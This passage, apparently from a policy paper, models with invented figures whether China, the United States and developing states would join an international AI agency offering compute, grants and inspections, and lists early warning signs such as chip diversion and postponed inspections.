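Chips or rented computing time meant for a developing state can end up with a Chinese laboratory. The United States responds by adding checks, such as the November 2026 rule on rented compute, and each check makes the offer slower and less certain for honest recipients. Letting China buy some chips legally would reduce this diversion, since a Chinese company that can get a licence has less reason to pay a reseller in Malaysia. That could make it safer to offer compute to states such as Kenya. If China stays out of the agency, the checks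 have to remain.

Sponsors can also promise the same influence twice. A guarantee that China can block any decision conflicts with a promise of equal votes. If 50 developing states shared six board seats on two-year terms, each would wait about 17 years between turns, yet an ambassador seeking ratifications could hint to each of four African governments that it would get the next seat. Publishing the rotation in the treaty would prevent this. Groups of states could also share a director, as they do at the IMF, which gave sub-Saharan Africa a third director in 2024.

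Seats also attract money. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it held a temporary seat. Great powers could likewise use aid to win votes on an AI agency's board whenever it had to decide whether one of them had broken the rules.

### Competing American and Chinese offers

Developing states can already get AI help without joining an agency. President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The US government helps with diplomacy and finance, including loans and guarantees. The stated aim is to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In February 2026 the White House added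 a Tech Corps, run through the Peace Corps, to send technically trained volunteers abroad.

China offers training and cooperation. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. That September, Beijing published an action plan and promised ten courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Chinese companies' open-weight models are free to download, and China's new cooperation organisation in Shanghai gives members a forum without inspections.

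The American programme mostly helps countries buy things, so it is worth less to a poor government than its headline value, and China's courses are small. But neither offer requires the recipient to limit AI training or admit the agency's inspectors, so a finance minister will ask why the agency's offer should come with more conditions.

If a great power withholds its help from states that join, the value of that help, A, becomes a cost of joining:

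p × V + S + X > C + L + A

In the invented example, the developing state needs an offer worth $19 million a year when A is zero. If a rival bid raises A to $10 million, the state needs $29 million. With a 0.6 chance of delivery, the sponsors then have to promise each state about $48 million a year instead of $32 million, or roughly $800 million a year more for 50 states. The bidding power could cause this increase by offering each state much less than the sponsors would have to add.

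Competition benefits the recipients, and sponsors should not expect them to give it up for nothing. It would be better to bring the competing powers' offers into the agency. Washington could count export packages towards its contribution, Beijing could count its courses, and both would deliver them only to members in good standing. Trager and colleagues describe a similar "no undercut" policy in existing export control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one supplier from turning to another. Adopting this approach in the agency would require both powers to agree.

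### A package that starts with the great powers

In the invented figures, the rival power gained 75 by joining and lost 90. A package that starts with the great powers would offer China and the United States the same inspections, equal limits on training and a blocking vote on new rules. It would also offer each a benefit worth 30 a year, with a 50% chance of being delivered. China would receive chips in yearly batches, and the United States would receive assured supplies of rare earths.

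Inspection raises the effect of joining on the other side's restraint from 0.4 to 0.55, so the safety term S rises from 40 to 55. The equal limits and the vote cut the strategic loss from 80 to 60, and hosting inspectors raises the compliance cost from 10 to 12.

| | Either power, if both join | Washington, if it sees little danger | Either power, if its rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, p × V | 15 | 15 | 0 |
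| Safety gained by joining, S | 55 | 11 | 0 |
| Exclusion avoided, X | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compliance cost, C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Strategic loss, L | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| **Gains minus losses** | **+3** | **−41** | **−87** |

Both powers join by a narrow margin. If the chance of delivery fell below 0.4, either would stay out, and Beijing could reasonably estimate it that low given American chip policy since 2025. In the middle column, the other side's restraint is worth 20 instead of 100, which is closer to the White House's public position. On those figures Washington stays out, and the offer of minerals would have to be worth well over 100 for it to join.

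The package fails completely if either power refuses, because the other would be accepting limits and inspectors and getting nothing in return. No realistic side payment would cover a gap of 87.

If both join, bringing in everyone else becomes much cheaper, because a non-member could not easily buy chips anywhere once American and Chinese suppliers acted together. Suppose this raised the cost of exclusion for a developing state from 20 to 35. The 200-chip share, worth $4.4 million, would then be just enough to persuade it, provided delivery was certain. Many governments would resent joining on those terms, and some would comply only on paper.

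### A package that starts with a broad membership

The alternative is to start with 50 developing states and a group of richer sponsors. Each developing state would be promised a grant of $15 million a year under multi-year pledges, which has an 80% chance of arriving. It would also be promised $10 million worth of access to AI models for cyber defence and other uses, which has a 50% chance of arriving. Training would cut its compliance cost from $30 million to $20 million. The package for all 50 states would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

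The table shows what happens if one power stays out. The grant shrinks by that power's share of UN dues, about a fifth for either the United States or China. Without Washington, access to American models becomes much less reliable. Exclusion from members' markets also matters less when a large market is outside the agency. The absent power also rewards states that stay away, and China's reward is larger because Washington's help is mainly sales and loans.

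| Millions of dollars a year | All pay | Washington out | Beijing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected grant | 12.0 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Expected model access | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety gained by joining, S | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclusion avoided, X | 20.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Compliance cost and strategic loss, C + L | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Rival offer lost, A | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| **Gains minus losses** | **+8.0** | **−9.6** | **−6.4** |

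The developing state stays out in both cases, but more money could bring it in. With a 0.8 chance of delivery, sponsors would have to promise each state another $12 million a year if the United States were absent, or $8 million if China were. For 50 states, that is $600 million or $400 million a year. Germany, Japan, Britain and France could together afford either amount. If China stayed out without bidding against the agency, the state would join with no extra money.

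This agency could survive without a great power, but it would do less for safety. By the 2025 estimate, it could govern at most about a quarter of the world's AI compute without the United States, and about a tenth without either power. It would still train regulators, improve cyber defences and write tests that the great powers might later adopt. The danger is that its members would settle for the grants and come to oppose stricter rules that might drive a donor away.

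### Early signs of failure

Trouble with the great-power package would be visible before anyone signed it. The American suspension of the affiliates rule and China's rare-earth waivers both run out on 10 January 2027. If the two governments cannot extend this simple exchange, or extend it only for weeks at a time, neither should expect a five-year promise of chips or minerals to hold. An unanswered message on the AI incident channel would be another bad sign.

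The most useful test after signing would be to compare each side's declaration with what satellites and chip sales records already show. A side might leave out a few sites by mistake, but not a building that draws 140 megawatts. Repeatedly postponed visits would also be a warning, especially if the host kept accepting its yearly chips. Neither power should deliver the next batch until the postponed visit has taken place.

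If membership is broad, the sponsors should track how much of the promised money arrives. If the other terms held, the developing state in the example would still join even if only about 27 cents of each promised grant dollar reached it. The Adaptation Fund's record of one dollar in six, or about 17 cents per dollar, would be too low. Governments might also take the first grant without appointing a regulator, or keep their membership while quietly refusing inspectors.

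Unusual use of the compute pool would point to diversion. A university that adapts language models will have busy weeks and idle ones, while an account that runs every chip at full capacity for three months is probably training a large model or selling its computing time. The agency could see that pattern in its own records if it ran the machines, but not if it had shipped the chips to fifty countries.
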